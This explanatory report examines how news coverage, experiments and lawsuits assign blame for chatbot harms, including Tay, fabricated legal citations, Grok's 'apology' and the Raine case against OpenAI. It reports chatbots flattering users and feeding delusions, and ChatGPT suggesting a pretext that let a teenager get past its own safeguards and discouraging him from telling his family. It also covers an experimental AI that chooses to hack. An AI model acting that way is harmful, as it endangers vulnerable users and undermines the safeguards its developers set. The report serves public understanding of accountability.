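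The Austrian articles rarely held anyone responsible. Only 161 of them, or 13.7 per cent, contained a claim about responsibility, and even among those that mentioned a risk, 68 per cent assigned responsibility to nobody. If an article describes a danger without saying who is responsible, the developer can escape blame even though the reporter hasn't blamed the user. The share of articles with a claim about responsibility rose over time, to one in four in 2018, and was much higher for algorithms (35 per cent) than for robots (7 per cent). The articles all predate ChatGPT, and more than half concerned robots, so the percentages are a poor guide to coverage of chatbots today.

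In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to identify and classify 36,793 harms described in 12,385 news articles. The articles were published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The share that mentioned socioeconomic and environmental risks, such as inequality, ranged from 25 per cent in Israel to 45 per cent in South Africa. The share that mentioned malicious use ranged from 31 per cent in the United States to 39 per cent in Australia. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), the same team's study of 27 countries, also found that societal risks got the most coverage.

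The category closest to the deaths of Setzer and Raine is "human-computer interaction", which covers over-reliance on AI, unsafe use and loss of human control over decisions. It received the least coverage, at 9.3 per cent of articles. So until late 2024, harm to people through their own use of AI was a small part of the news about AI's dangers. GPT-4o was also least accurate on this category when the researchers checked its classifications against their own.

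Allaham and colleagues coded which risks appeared in articles, not who was blamed for them, so blame can't be inferred from their categories. In right-leaning American outlets, "malicious use" featured in 43 per cent of articles, but the category covered more than misuse by ordinary users. It included complaints that the government was using AI to suppress conservative opinion. The researchers also had to leave out articles behind paywalls, so their sample probably overlaps very little with Lee and Park's.

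### How blame varies with the harm

Much of the difference in whom coverage blames may come from the relationship between the user and the victim, which varies with the kind of chatbot harm. The table lists four kinds, and the evidence for only two of them comes from a count of articles.

| Harm | Who suffers | What the user did | Who mostly gets the blame | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-health crisis | The user and the family | Confided in the chatbot | The chatbot | Count of 71 articles |
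| Abusive posts by a chatbot | The people insulted | Provoked the chatbot | Users | Count of 56 stories |
| False citations in court | The client, the other side and the court | Filed them without checking | The person who filed | Court records and illustrations |
| Faked nude images | The person pictured | Made or shared the image | The person who made or shared it | Case study |

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day, after users fed it racist and misogynistic remarks and it began producing its own. For *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) coded 56 stories about Tay from Spanish and English-language outlets. Forty per cent of the stories held Twitter users responsible, and 17 per cent held Microsoft responsible. Most of the stories that explained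 the failure repeated Microsoft's account of a coordinated attack. A third described Tay as though it were a person, or as a "baby robot" that its abusers had harmed, while only 12 per cent treated the groups Tay had insulted as victims.

This is the clearest quantified example of the pattern critics describe. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues thought the coverage was misleading. They argued that users were responsible for their own messages but not for Tay's, because its designers should have foreseen the danger. But the Tay stories differ from those about Setzer and Raine in ways that favoured Microsoft. The users were anonymous and had behaved badly, and there was no grieving family or lawsuit. Reporters also had far less experience of chatbots going wrong.

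### False citations

Researchers do not appear to have counted whom news stories blame when someone files a court document containing invented cases. There is a record of whom the courts punish, though, and reporters are likely to follow a court's ruling when they cover it. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers submitted cases that ChatGPT had made up. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) notes that a federal court sanctioned two attorneys and their firm and imposed a financial penalty. Reporters covering such a ruling start from a judge's decision against a named lawyer, whereas those covering the Raine case started from a complaint against a named company.

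A personal-responsibility frame is mostly fair to lawyers like those in *Mata*. The American Bar Association has told lawyers to understand the limits of generative AI and check what it produces. The lawyers in *Mata* went beyond carelessness by also giving the court sworn statements that the cases they cited were real, as *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) recounts.

Reporters covering these filings still have reason to write about the product as well, because it fails often. The same paper argues that invented legal authorities are not random, unpredictable glitches. Popchanovska and colleagues cite research in which general-purpose language models gave false answers to between 58 and 88 per cent of checkable questions about American federal cases. Specialised research tools from two major legal publishers did so in more than 17 per cent of queries. *Commit or Abstain?*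 (2026) reports that the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

Coverage that focuses on careless lawyers also misrepresents who files these documents. The updated text of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that, as of April 2026, a public tracker listed 1,345 incidents, of which 803 involved people representing themselves, 509 involved attorneys and 16 involved judges. About 60 per cent therefore involved people with no professional duty to check citations. According to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), these people are also the least able to spot a false citation, because they lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. An article that treats them like the lawyers in *Mata* blames people who had much less control over the error.

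By October 2026 the tracker listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from that year. *Who Checks the Citations?* argues that sanctions come too late, are applied unevenly and don't change the underlying conditions. The rising count is consistent with that, but more people also used AI in 2026, and courts probably got better at catching them. Lawmakers and bar associations have so far mostly added duties for people who file court documents. The State Bar of California has proposed that lawyers verify their citations, and Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing vouch that its citations are genuine. Neither proposal would require anything of the company that made the AI tool.

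Some general reporting on AI errors also leaves the remedy to users. One critic, in ScheerPost's *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (2026), accuses the Wall Street Journal of treating such errors as a minor drawback of neat research and advising readers to check the results with "more AI". This is a hostile reading of one newspaper's advice, so it is only an illustration of how an article can give users treatment responsibility without blaming them for anything.

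### Faked nude images

With sexualised images, the user is usually the wrongdoer and someone else is the victim. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public archive built mainly from news articles. It looks closely at how people responded in 2023 when students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. Parents organised, the police investigated, the school promised to educate its pupils, and a 14-year-old victim and her mother lobbied lawmakers in Washington.

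Most of the demands targeted the people who had made or shared the images. New Jersey committed to drafting laws making this a crime. Two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill that would do the same, though it would also require AI tools to disclose that an image was generated. Richards and colleagues found that the wider debate over such images overlooked the social media companies, whose services let people share the images without revealing who made them or with what tool. They describe a similar case in Almendralejo, Spain, where someone used an AI app to make young girls in photographs appear naked.

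Richards and colleagues also found that incidents with no known developer or operator, most of which involved deepfakes, drew some of the strongest public demands for action. Incidents in which one identifiable company had both built and run the system were less likely than others to have a recorded response, so having a company to name did not by itself bring more accountability. The archive is a weak basis for general claims because it holds only a small fraction of reported incidents, nearly all from English-language media, and a few volunteers submitted many of them. The researchers therefore compare similar incidents and do not estimate how common each kind is.

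Blaming the perpetrator in Westfield was not a mistake and did not shift blame onto a victim. But it may still have had the effect Maitra and colleagues fear, because a law against sharing images does little to change the tools that make them. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect. The database lists no known developer for the Westfield images, so reporters had no company to hold to account. When a mainstream chatbot produces such an image, its maker is usually easy to identify, and reporters can ask why the company allowed it.

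## When the chatbot itself is blamed

In the review of 71 articles on mental-health crises, reporters mostly attributed the harm to the chatbot's behaviour. Critics say that such coverage protects companies, because a chatbot can't pay damages or change its own design. Unlike personal-responsibility frames, this coverage need not blame the user. Experiments give the critics some support, though less than they assume. Verb choice seems to matter less than whether the story names the company and describes what it did.

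### How a sentence can leave out the company

A reporter could describe what happened to Alan Pryce, the invented bus driver, in at least three ways.

| Subject of the sentence | Sentence |
|---|---|
| The chatbot | "An app told Alan Pryce to stop taking his heart tablets." |
| The user | "Alan Pryce stopped taking his heart tablets after consulting an app." |
| The developer | "A software company sold Alan Pryce an app that gave out untested medical advice." |

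All three sentences could be true at once. The first uses agentive language but doesn't blame Pryce. If anything, it excuses him, because he only did as the app told him. But it leaves out the company, which the third sentence puts first. Someone who reads the first sentence instead of the third may therefore blame the company less without blaming Pryce more. They may shift that blame to the app or assign less blame overall.

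Linguists have reason to expect an effect like this. They argue that readers tend to treat the subject of a transitive verb, one that takes an object, as someone who meant to act and caused the result. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, describe a well-known test by Fausey and Boroditsky. Some participants read that Mrs Smith "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth", while others read that the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more. A later team that committed to its analysis plan in advance found the same.

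English also lets a writer describe a thing, rather than a person, as acting. In other experiments that Petersen and Almor cite, people assigned more responsibility to radon gas when the text described the gas this way. Nobody manufactures radon, so those experiments couldn't show how such wording affects the blame people assign to a manufacturer.

Chatbot companies also describe errors as something the chatbot does. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it warned that the chatbot "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", without saying who was responsible for those answers. Air Canada explicitly argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost the case in 2024.

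### Grok's apology

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on Musk's social network X. NBC News reported the aftermath under the headline "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts". *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, objects that Grok had not apologised for anything. xAI had posted a statement explaining what went wrong, and NBC repeatedly attributed the company's words to Grok.

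The verb "apologise" matters more here than most verbs would, because people who apologise accept fault and imply that they will do better. The headline attributes both the fault and the implied promise to Grok instead of xAI, so a reader could conclude that the culprit had confessed and the matter was closed, although nobody at the company had answered any questions.

The essay's other main example is a Wall Street Journal phone alert about Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old man on the autism spectrum. While using ChatGPT, Irwin came to believe that he had found a way to travel faster than light, and he went to hospital several times with manic episodes. His mother asked ChatGPT to report what went wrong, and it generated text to match. The alert presented this requested text as ChatGPT's "stunning moment of self reflection", in which it had admitted to feeding his delusions.

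The Journal's article contained much more damaging material about OpenAI. Miles Brundage, a former employee, told the reporter that the risks of chatbots flattering their users had been known for years, and that OpenAI and other companies had put off fixing the problem to ship new models. This gave people who read the whole article good reason to blame OpenAI, but the alert showed only a chatbot expressing remorse.

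Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) extends the argument to laws and government contracts. Its central example is the phrase "AI makes a decision", which conflates a system producing an output with a person or institution deciding to act on it. Only the second is a decision for the purposes of accountability. The commentary recommends keeping "decide" for people and institutions, and using verbs such as "score", "rank" and "classify" for software. It also recommends naming each party. Lawmakers could specify which contractor runs a face-matching program, who trained it and what threshold it uses, instead of writing that AI verifies identity.

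The critics want reporters to avoid verbs that suit only people and to name the company, but they don't always separate these requests. The Present Age's replacement for the NBC headline is "Musk's AI Company Apologizes After Chatbot Posts Hitler Praise". It puts the company first and says that it apologized, but the chatbot still "posts". A reporter can also use agentive language while accusing the developer, as the Guardian did in its August 2025 headline about Adam Raine.

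Agentive language is common in the news, though alerts as extreme as the Journal's are probably unusual. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) analysed 18,032 articles about AI, published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. About 1,600 were mainly about language models, the technology behind chatbots. Of these, 45.5 per cent presented the technology as something that acts, but only 8.8 per cent also described it as thinking or understanding, and none gave it feelings. Reporters seldom disputed the idea that the technology acts. Only about 6 per cent of the sentences with a language model as their subject contained a denial.

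The use of mental words varied by outlet but not by region, so it may depend on a newsroom's habits. Nguyen and Wischnewski also found that writers used human-like language for different purposes. Some repeated a company's marketing, some wanted a short explanation, and some were attacking the product, for example by calling chatbots "bullshitters". Such attacks are unlikely to improve a reader's opinion of the developer. However, most of the articles were not about a user's death or illness, and they appeared before most of the lawsuits, so agentive language may be more or less common in stories about harm.

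### Two tests of the wording

Petersen and Almor ran the most direct test of the critics' claim. They had 122 psychology and linguistics students at the University of South Carolina read a short story in which an AI model called "Dr. A.I." gave dangerous health advice and many patients were hospitalized. One version described the AI as the one acting, and the other described it as an instrument. The students then rated, from 1 to 100, how responsible the AI, the company that created it and the patients were for the outcome. They also rated their own experience with AI.

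On average, the students held the company most responsible (70), then the AI (49), then the patients (43). Agentive wording lowered the company's rating. It raised the AI's rating only among students with little experience of AI, and it had no significant effect on the patients' rating. Among more experienced students, the company's rating therefore fell without a significant rise in the AI's or the patients'. Petersen and Almor think these students took in the idea that the AI had acted but were unwilling to hold a machine accountable as if it were a person.

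Critics fear this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. The two groups' average ratings did not differ. Averages summarize these answers poorly, because many students gave the company 100 and the AI's ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100. Petersen and Almor therefore used a model that relies on the order of the ratings and accounts for experience. That choice is reasonable, but the effect appears only after the adjustment.

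The z and p-value reported for the effect on the company in that model also do not match. The z, which measures how far the result lies from zero relative to its uncertainty, is -2.01. The p-value, the chance of a result at least that large if wording made no difference, is reported as 0.036, but a z of -2.01 gives about 0.044 in an ordinary two-sided test. Both values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the correct one is closer to it.

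Petersen and Almor also report that the effect on the company was stronger among students with more AI experience. However, the estimate for the wording is negative and the estimate for how the effect changes with experience is positive. Opposite signs normally mean that an effect shrinks or reverses as experience grows. The way they coded the variables might explain this, but until someone repeats the experiment, the finding about experienced readers is its least secure result. The students also had little AI experience, with half rating theirs at 10 out of 100 or lower.

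A much larger experiment found almost no effect from human-like wording. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 815 American adults without a background in computer science in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Of these, 718 read three articles adapted from published explainers, either about language models or about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. About half read a human-like version. One passage in it stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers wrote the plain versions by replacing verbs that suit people or by rewriting sentences so that people used the AI as a tool.

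Before and after reading, participants considered six short accounts of harm and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible. In one account, a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer wrong allergy information, and the customer had a life-threatening reaction.

The researchers compared the two versions with Bayes factors, which measure whether the data fit better with an effect or with no effect. For both technologies together, the data favoured no effect on any of the three rankings. For the articles about language models alone, they favoured no effect on the developer's ranking and were inconclusive about the user's and the AI's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, says that the way people talk about AI strongly influences how they think about it. If so, that influence hardly showed after participants read three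 explainers in one sitting.

The method could detect a change of mind. The other 97 participants read alarming articles, including one about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, leaving Google to warn of its dangers. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. But the data favoured little or no change in how they ranked the user and the developer, and were inconclusive about the AI. Readers can apparently become more worried about AI in general without becoming more willing to blame its developers. This conclusion is tentative because Hou and colleagues used different accounts of harm before and after the reading, and a difference between the two sets could have hidden a small shift.

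The large experiment doesn't overturn the small one's findings, because the two tested different things. Petersen and Almor changed the wording of the harm story. Hou and colleagues changed the wording of neutral explainers, then had all participants judge the same accounts of harm. Some of those accounts already described the chatbot as acting, as in the restaurant example, "the chatbot gives incorrect information". Their experiment therefore shows that human-like language in general reading mostly doesn't carry over into later judgements. It doesn't show how readers respond to such language in a report of the harm, such as "Grok issues apology".

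Rankings are also a coarse measure. A reader who comes to blame the company much less, but still more than the chatbot and the user, gives the same ranking as before. Each reader also took part in only one session. Hou and colleagues point out that an effect too small for them to detect could still matter if millions of people read such language for years.

### Chatbots with names and hobbies

Some journalists go beyond active verbs and describe a chatbot's personality. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Joo tested whether people who see a mind in an AI blame it more and blame the humans around it less. Participants who saw a mind in the AI blamed it more in all three studies, but whether they blamed the humans less depended on how they had to answer.

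In the first study, 180 people read accounts based on real incidents, such as photo software labelling pictures of Black people as gorillas. They divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of mind they attributed to the AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about four percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about three fewer for the company. The programmer's and the government's shares did not change significantly. Because these results were correlational, Joo then ran two experiments.

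In one of these, some participants read about an AI called Tay, a "tall 30-year-old male" who liked hiking and owned a dog, while others read about a nameless program. This time they rated each party separately. Tay got more blame than the nameless program, but the company did not get less blame. Blame for the humans rose slightly, but not significantly.

In the last experiment, participants again divided up 100 per cent of the blame, here after an AI on a video service had shown violent clips to a three-year-old. Those who read that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. Both differences were weak. Joo tested only for a change in the predicted direction, and ordinary two-sided tests would put both p-values between 0.08 and 0.09.

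The company's share of the blame can fall even when readers think no better of the company. Suppose a reader rates the company's fault at 6 and a nameless program's at 2, which gives the company 75 per cent of the blame and the program 25. If the name and the guitar raise the program's rating to 4, the company's share falls to 60 per cent, although the reader still rates its fault at 6. The separate ratings are therefore better evidence of what people think of the company.

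Even so, dividing blame into shares may resemble some real situations. A headline has room for one or two names, and a legislator has time to pursue only a few culprits. In those cases, attention to Tony may well draw attention away from the company, even if nobody's opinion of the company has improved. Joo also found that the company received more blame than the AI even when the AI had a personality, so the AI was at most a partial scapegoat.

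People differ widely in whether they will blame a machine. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 people on AI systems that make important decisions about others. The best predictor of how much participants blamed the AI was whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. Participants who thought it did blamed the AI about as much as its developers and users, while the rest did not blame it. This fits the students' answers about Dr. A.I., which clustered at none, half and all of the blame.

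When a system's explanation for its decision cited a person's race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but they did not blame the AI more. Across the three studies, how unfair a decision was mostly affected blame for developers, and how harmful it was mostly affected blame for users. The "users" in these studies were people who applied an AI to someone else, so the result doesn't mean that readers will blame a teenage chatbot user more when the harm is greater. It does suggest that a reporter who documents what was wrong with a product can increase blame for its developer, even among readers who also blame the machine.

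### Who chose the harmful act

Carro and Lagnado changed the facts of their bank-hack story, including who had decided what, but kept its style much the same. They also told some participants what the developer had done. The table shows the average blame for each party on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the hack | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
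| The user ordered the hack, and the developer had released the AI despite knowing that it could help attack banks | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| The user asked for money, the AI chose to hack, and the developer had not tested it enough | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants put more blame on whichever of the two, the user or the AI, had chosen the illegal means. Giving the AI more independence than that made no difference. When the AI also set its own goal, to gain influence in society, participants blamed the AI and the user each almost exactly as much as when the AI had chosen only the means.

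When the AI had chosen to hack, naming a negligent developer lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36, even though the new version also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised to go grocery shopping. The AI's blame fell only from 74 to 68, which could easily be chance. Naming the developer therefore seems to have shifted blame away from the user rather than the AI. Critics of agentive language tend to assume that blame shifts between the chatbot and the company, so that more for one means less for the other.

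The evidence that the user's blame fell is weak. It comes from comparing two separate groups of participants, the p-value was 0.044, and the analysis did not show that the user's blame fell by significantly more than the AI's. Also, only the story that left out the developer explained that the user wanted the money for a political campaign. When the user had ordered the hack, naming the developer did not change how much he was blamed.

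The contrast between the first and third rows helps explain why companies care about the word "misuse". Readers who accept that the user chose the harmful act will probably blame the user heavily, whatever else they learn about the company. They are likely to put the blame elsewhere if they think the user asked for something ordinary and the harm originated with the product.

Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles. In one version the AI told the man to break into bank accounts, and he did. Participants gave him 87 for blame and the AI 57. When the AI told him only to make money and the hacking was his own idea, they gave him 94 and the AI 26. These versions are the closest to a story in which a chatbot encourages someone to act, and they suggest that people do not excuse an adult who commits a crime after such encouragement. They are a poor guide to cases like those of Setzer and Raine,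 children who died and had harmed nobody else, because the man was an adult who robbed strangers.

In another experiment, the story explained that a language model had planned the hack and a separate tool had carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, participants rated the user's blame at 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single system, although the user had done the same thing in both versions. Participants could raise one rating without lowering another. They seem to blame the user less when there are more culprits, so a reporter who describes the companies and components behind a chatbot may protect the user from blame more than one who only chooses verbs carefully.

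In all of these experiments, researchers named the company when they asked for opinions of it, which gave participants a reminder that Iyengar's open questions avoided. Someone who glances at the headline "Grok issues apology" gets no such reminder and may not think of xAI at all. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to show people real headlines and ask an open question about who was responsible.

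## Who supplies reporters with an account of blame

Reporters who blame a company for a chatbot harm usually rely on accounts that other people supply. Hudon and colleagues recorded the type of evidence in 61 of their articles on mental-health crises. The evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 articles, family testimony in 8, a lawsuit or complaint in 7, and a police or medical document in only one. Families often hold the logs and their lawyers write the complaints, so much of the evidence comes from people who already blame the developer. Developers also supply accounts. OpenAI has blamed a user in court, but many reporters focused on OpenAI when they covered that claim.

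### From a phone to a lawsuit

After Adam Raine died, his father searched his iPhone, expecting text messages or social media to explain the death. He found months of conversations with ChatGPT instead. The New York Times reported the story when the family sued, and the Oman Observer ran the same article as *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*. Matthew and Maria Raine had set up a foundation to help bereaved families pay for funerals, but after reading the conversations they decided to use it to warn other families about chatbots. A friend suggested a lawsuit and introduced them to Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, which had already helped Megan Garcia sue Character.AI. Jain filed the suit with Edelson, a Chicago law firm that specialises in suing technology companies.

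Maria Raine's reaction to the conversations was "ChatGPT killed my son". Nobody can sue a chatbot, so her lawyers had to direct the accusation at people or companies. The Raines' *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Edelson PC, 2025) names three OpenAI companies and Sam Altman as defendants, and allows employees and investors to be added later.

A lawsuit gives reporters an episodic story with a corporate culprit because the plaintiffs have to show that a particular defendant's conduct or product harmed a particular person. Their lawyers therefore describe one life in detail and trace the harm back to the company. They have little reason to dwell on anyone they aren't suing, such as a school or a doctor. The Raines' complaint begins with a boy who wanted help with his schoolwork and reaches OpenAI's internal disputes much later. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against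 OpenAI, which needed no bereaved family as plaintiff, begins instead with the growth of the AI industry and its share of the US stock market.

The Raines' lawyers also made their story easy to report. On the day they filed suit, they issued a press release, Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), which included quotations from the father, a link to the complaint and family photographs, and an address for interview requests. It quoted Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, who called the death "not an isolated incident" and blamed an industry focused on market dominance. This gave reporters a thematic explanation to go with a single case. According to the center's *Litigation Case Study*, the group advised the lawyers, helped launch the case and "drove vital messaging" about ChatGPT's flattery, memory and human-like design.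 Its staff and arguments then appeared on NBC News, Fox News and Bloomberg.

Reporters also have a legal reason to rely on complaints. Most American states protect them from defamation claims when they give a fair and accurate account of a court document, so repeating a family's accusation from a complaint is safer than making it independently.

### The design claims in the first reports

The New York Times article and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) appeared on the day of the filing. Fortune published Arshad's *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (2025) the next day. The table shows how many of these three reports included each of the complaint's main claims about the product.

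| Claim in the complaint | Reports that carried it |
|---|---|
| The death was the predictable result of "deliberate design choices" | 3 |
| OpenAI's systems detected the danger but never ended the conversations | 2 |
| ChatGPT's human-like manner and flattery contributed to the death | 1 |
| ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text but kept talking about self-harm | 1 |
| OpenAI rushed the model to market | 1 |
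| OpenAI squeezed months of safety tests into one week | 0 |
| The memory that stored Adam's personal details was on by default | 0 |

All three reporters quoted the same sentence, in which the lawyers call the death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the result of design. The sentence sums up the product-design frame in a line that fits easily in a news story. The lawyers reused it, almost word for word, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) for Allan Brooks, whose delusions damaged his finances and reputation, and in an *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) for Jacob Irwin, whose delusions centred on a theory of faster-than-light travel.

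The New York Times quoted the complaint's claim that OpenAI had designed features "to foster psychological dependency" but left out the list of features that follows it, which contains most of the engineering detail that would support the claim. Readers could learn that the family blamed the chatbot's design, but not much about how it was designed.

Some of the lawyers' evidence came from the press. They attributed the claim about one week of safety tests to "reports", and drew on public remarks by former employees. They had not yet seen OpenAI's internal documents, so they made their claims about the company on "information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes but cannot yet prove. Fortune's headline then attributed the accusation of a rushed launch to the lawyers, though it had come partly from earlier news reports.

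Reporters also repeated numbers from the complaint, sometimes without naming the source. Arshad reported as fact that Adam had mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. Matthew Raine later told senators that the second figure came from the family's own analysis of the chats (Raine, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). The comparison is weak evidence that ChatGPT encouraged Adam, because ChatGPT's replies could be much longer than his messages, and a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide.

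Bloomberg Government, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times all printed OpenAI's brief first reply, which offered sympathies and promised to review the filing. A company facing a lawsuit has good reason to say little, because the plaintiffs can use its words in court. But on the same day OpenAI published a blog post about planned safeguards, which Bloomberg Government and Fortune reported. The New York Times obtained a more useful response, in which OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

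The New York Times article also went furthest beyond the complaint. It reported that Adam had switched to online schooling because of illness, took medication and read novels about suicide. Jonathan Singer, an expert in suicide prevention, told the newspaper that the reason people think about ending their lives is "rarely one thing". The article also explained why OpenAI lets ChatGPT continue talking to people in distress.

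Experts such as Singer are the usual check on a family's account. Hudon and colleagues found that 48 of the 71 articles they reviewed quoted an expert, but noted that the experts were often mixed with legal advocates. The source list in an article by Tuquero (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, shows how this happens. It includes five researchers and clinicians, two advocacy groups, one of the Raines' lawyers and an OpenAI spokesperson, who referred Tuquero to a public statement. Tuquero named one of the advocacy groups, the Center for Humane Technology, and gave the job title of the person quoted, but did not mention that the group had advised the Raines' lawyers.

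### OpenAI's misuse defence

OpenAI filed its answer to the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. In the passage TechSpot quotes, the company's lawyers said Adam's death was "caused or contributed to" by his own "misuse" of ChatGPT, and added several variations, including "unforeseeable use". They gave four main grounds for this.

The first was the terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its protections. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Adam had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. Matthew Raine had told senators a month earlier that ChatGPT suggested the pretext his son used, and the New York Times reported the same based on the chats. If so, ChatGPT helped Adam evade a safeguard it was meant to enforce.

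OpenAI also pointed to his age, because its terms require anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent. The Raines knew that he used ChatGPT but thought of it as a homework helper. They allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16, so the company's system had the information it needed to treat him as a child.

Claims Journal (2025) reported that Adam told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts went back several years before he started using it. The family's complaint supports this, quoting him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This history is OpenAI's best evidence that ChatGPT was not the only cause. But the Raines' case doesn't require it to be the only cause, and a history of suicidal thoughts makes a chatbot's response more important.

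OpenAI's lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. They also said that, by his own account, people had ignored his cries for help, which moved some of the responsibility to those around him. His father, Matthew Raine, told senators that many of the conversations included no referral, that the warnings never ended a conversation, and that ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from letting his family see signs of his plans. He called it "offensive" to shift responsibility for a dangerous product to parents.

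According to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*, the family's lawyers later gave his account data to the Washington Post, which found 74 warnings about suicide. That total may be consistent with OpenAI's, because OpenAI also counted advice to talk to someone he trusted.

Each side accused the other of selecting evidence. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint contained "selective portions" of the chats. It had submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, which it described as a way to limit the exposure of sensitive material. The Raines had declined to give the New York Times the full transcript, but in December they chose to keep only part of it sealed. Until then, reporters depended largely on excerpts chosen by one side or the other.

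Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The main question is whether OpenAI could have foreseen what happened, because misuse is a weaker defence when a company could have expected it. OpenAI clearly expected some users to talk about suicide, since it banned the use in its terms and trained ChatGPT to respond to it. But defendants commonly list every possible defence in their first answer to keep the right to raise it later, so "unforeseeable use" may be more a lawyer's precaution than the company's considered explanation of the death.

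Reporters treated OpenAI's defence as an attempt to blame the boy rather than as a precaution. The Guardian's headline said that the company blamed his suicide on misuse, and OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) lists a similar headline from the Spanish newspaper Público. PC Gamer called it unbelievable that OpenAI would base any of its defence on the terms of use. The Bloomberg report in Claims Journal was more favourable to the company and opened with the 100 referrals. Tobacco companies had also pointed to their customers' choices in court, but OpenAI was blaming a dead 16-year-old, and this became another reason to criticise it. Reporters might be more receptive if the user were an adult who had lost money.

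### Altman's case for trusting adults

Altman makes a broader argument about responsibility, which is easier to justify than the misuse defence because it concerns adults. He told a Senate hearing in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool", according to Maitra and colleagues. In October, he defended a decision to allow erotica for adults by writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, in Fortune). He compared the policy to R-rated films, which are restricted for children but not for adults. Futurism reported that he made exceptions for harm to others and for users in a mental-health crisis.

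Much of the argument's force comes from the number of users. Altman wrote in January 2026, in a post quoted by TechRadar, that almost a billion people use ChatGPT and some of them may be in a fragile state. Any rule strict enough to stop every dangerous conversation would also stop many useful ones, because novelists write about suicide, nurses ask about overdoses, and bereaved people want to talk about death. To tell them apart from someone in danger, OpenAI would have to watch private conversations more closely, which many users would resent. Adults may drink and ride motorcycles, and it would be odd to give a company more power over what they discuss than most people would give a government.

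A chatbot's refusal to talk can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. A member of OpenAI's safety team told the New York Times that an earlier version of ChatGPT gave a helpline number and would not talk further. Users found this jarring, and experts advised the company that continued dialogue might offer better support. The article also mentions a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, some of whom said they no longer had suicidal thoughts.

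This argument does not cover Adam Raine, who was a child in crisis and so falls under both of Altman's exceptions for vulnerable users. It also works only if OpenAI can recognise such users, and the company began to introduce age prediction after Raine died. For adults, the comparison with films is imperfect because a film is the same for every viewer, so someone can rate it in advance, while a chatbot adapts to each person over months. Brooks is an adult and, according to his lawyers, had no history of mental illness. He could hardly have managed a risk responsibly if nobody had told him about it, and his lawyers allege that OpenAI gave no warning.

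### Research on sources

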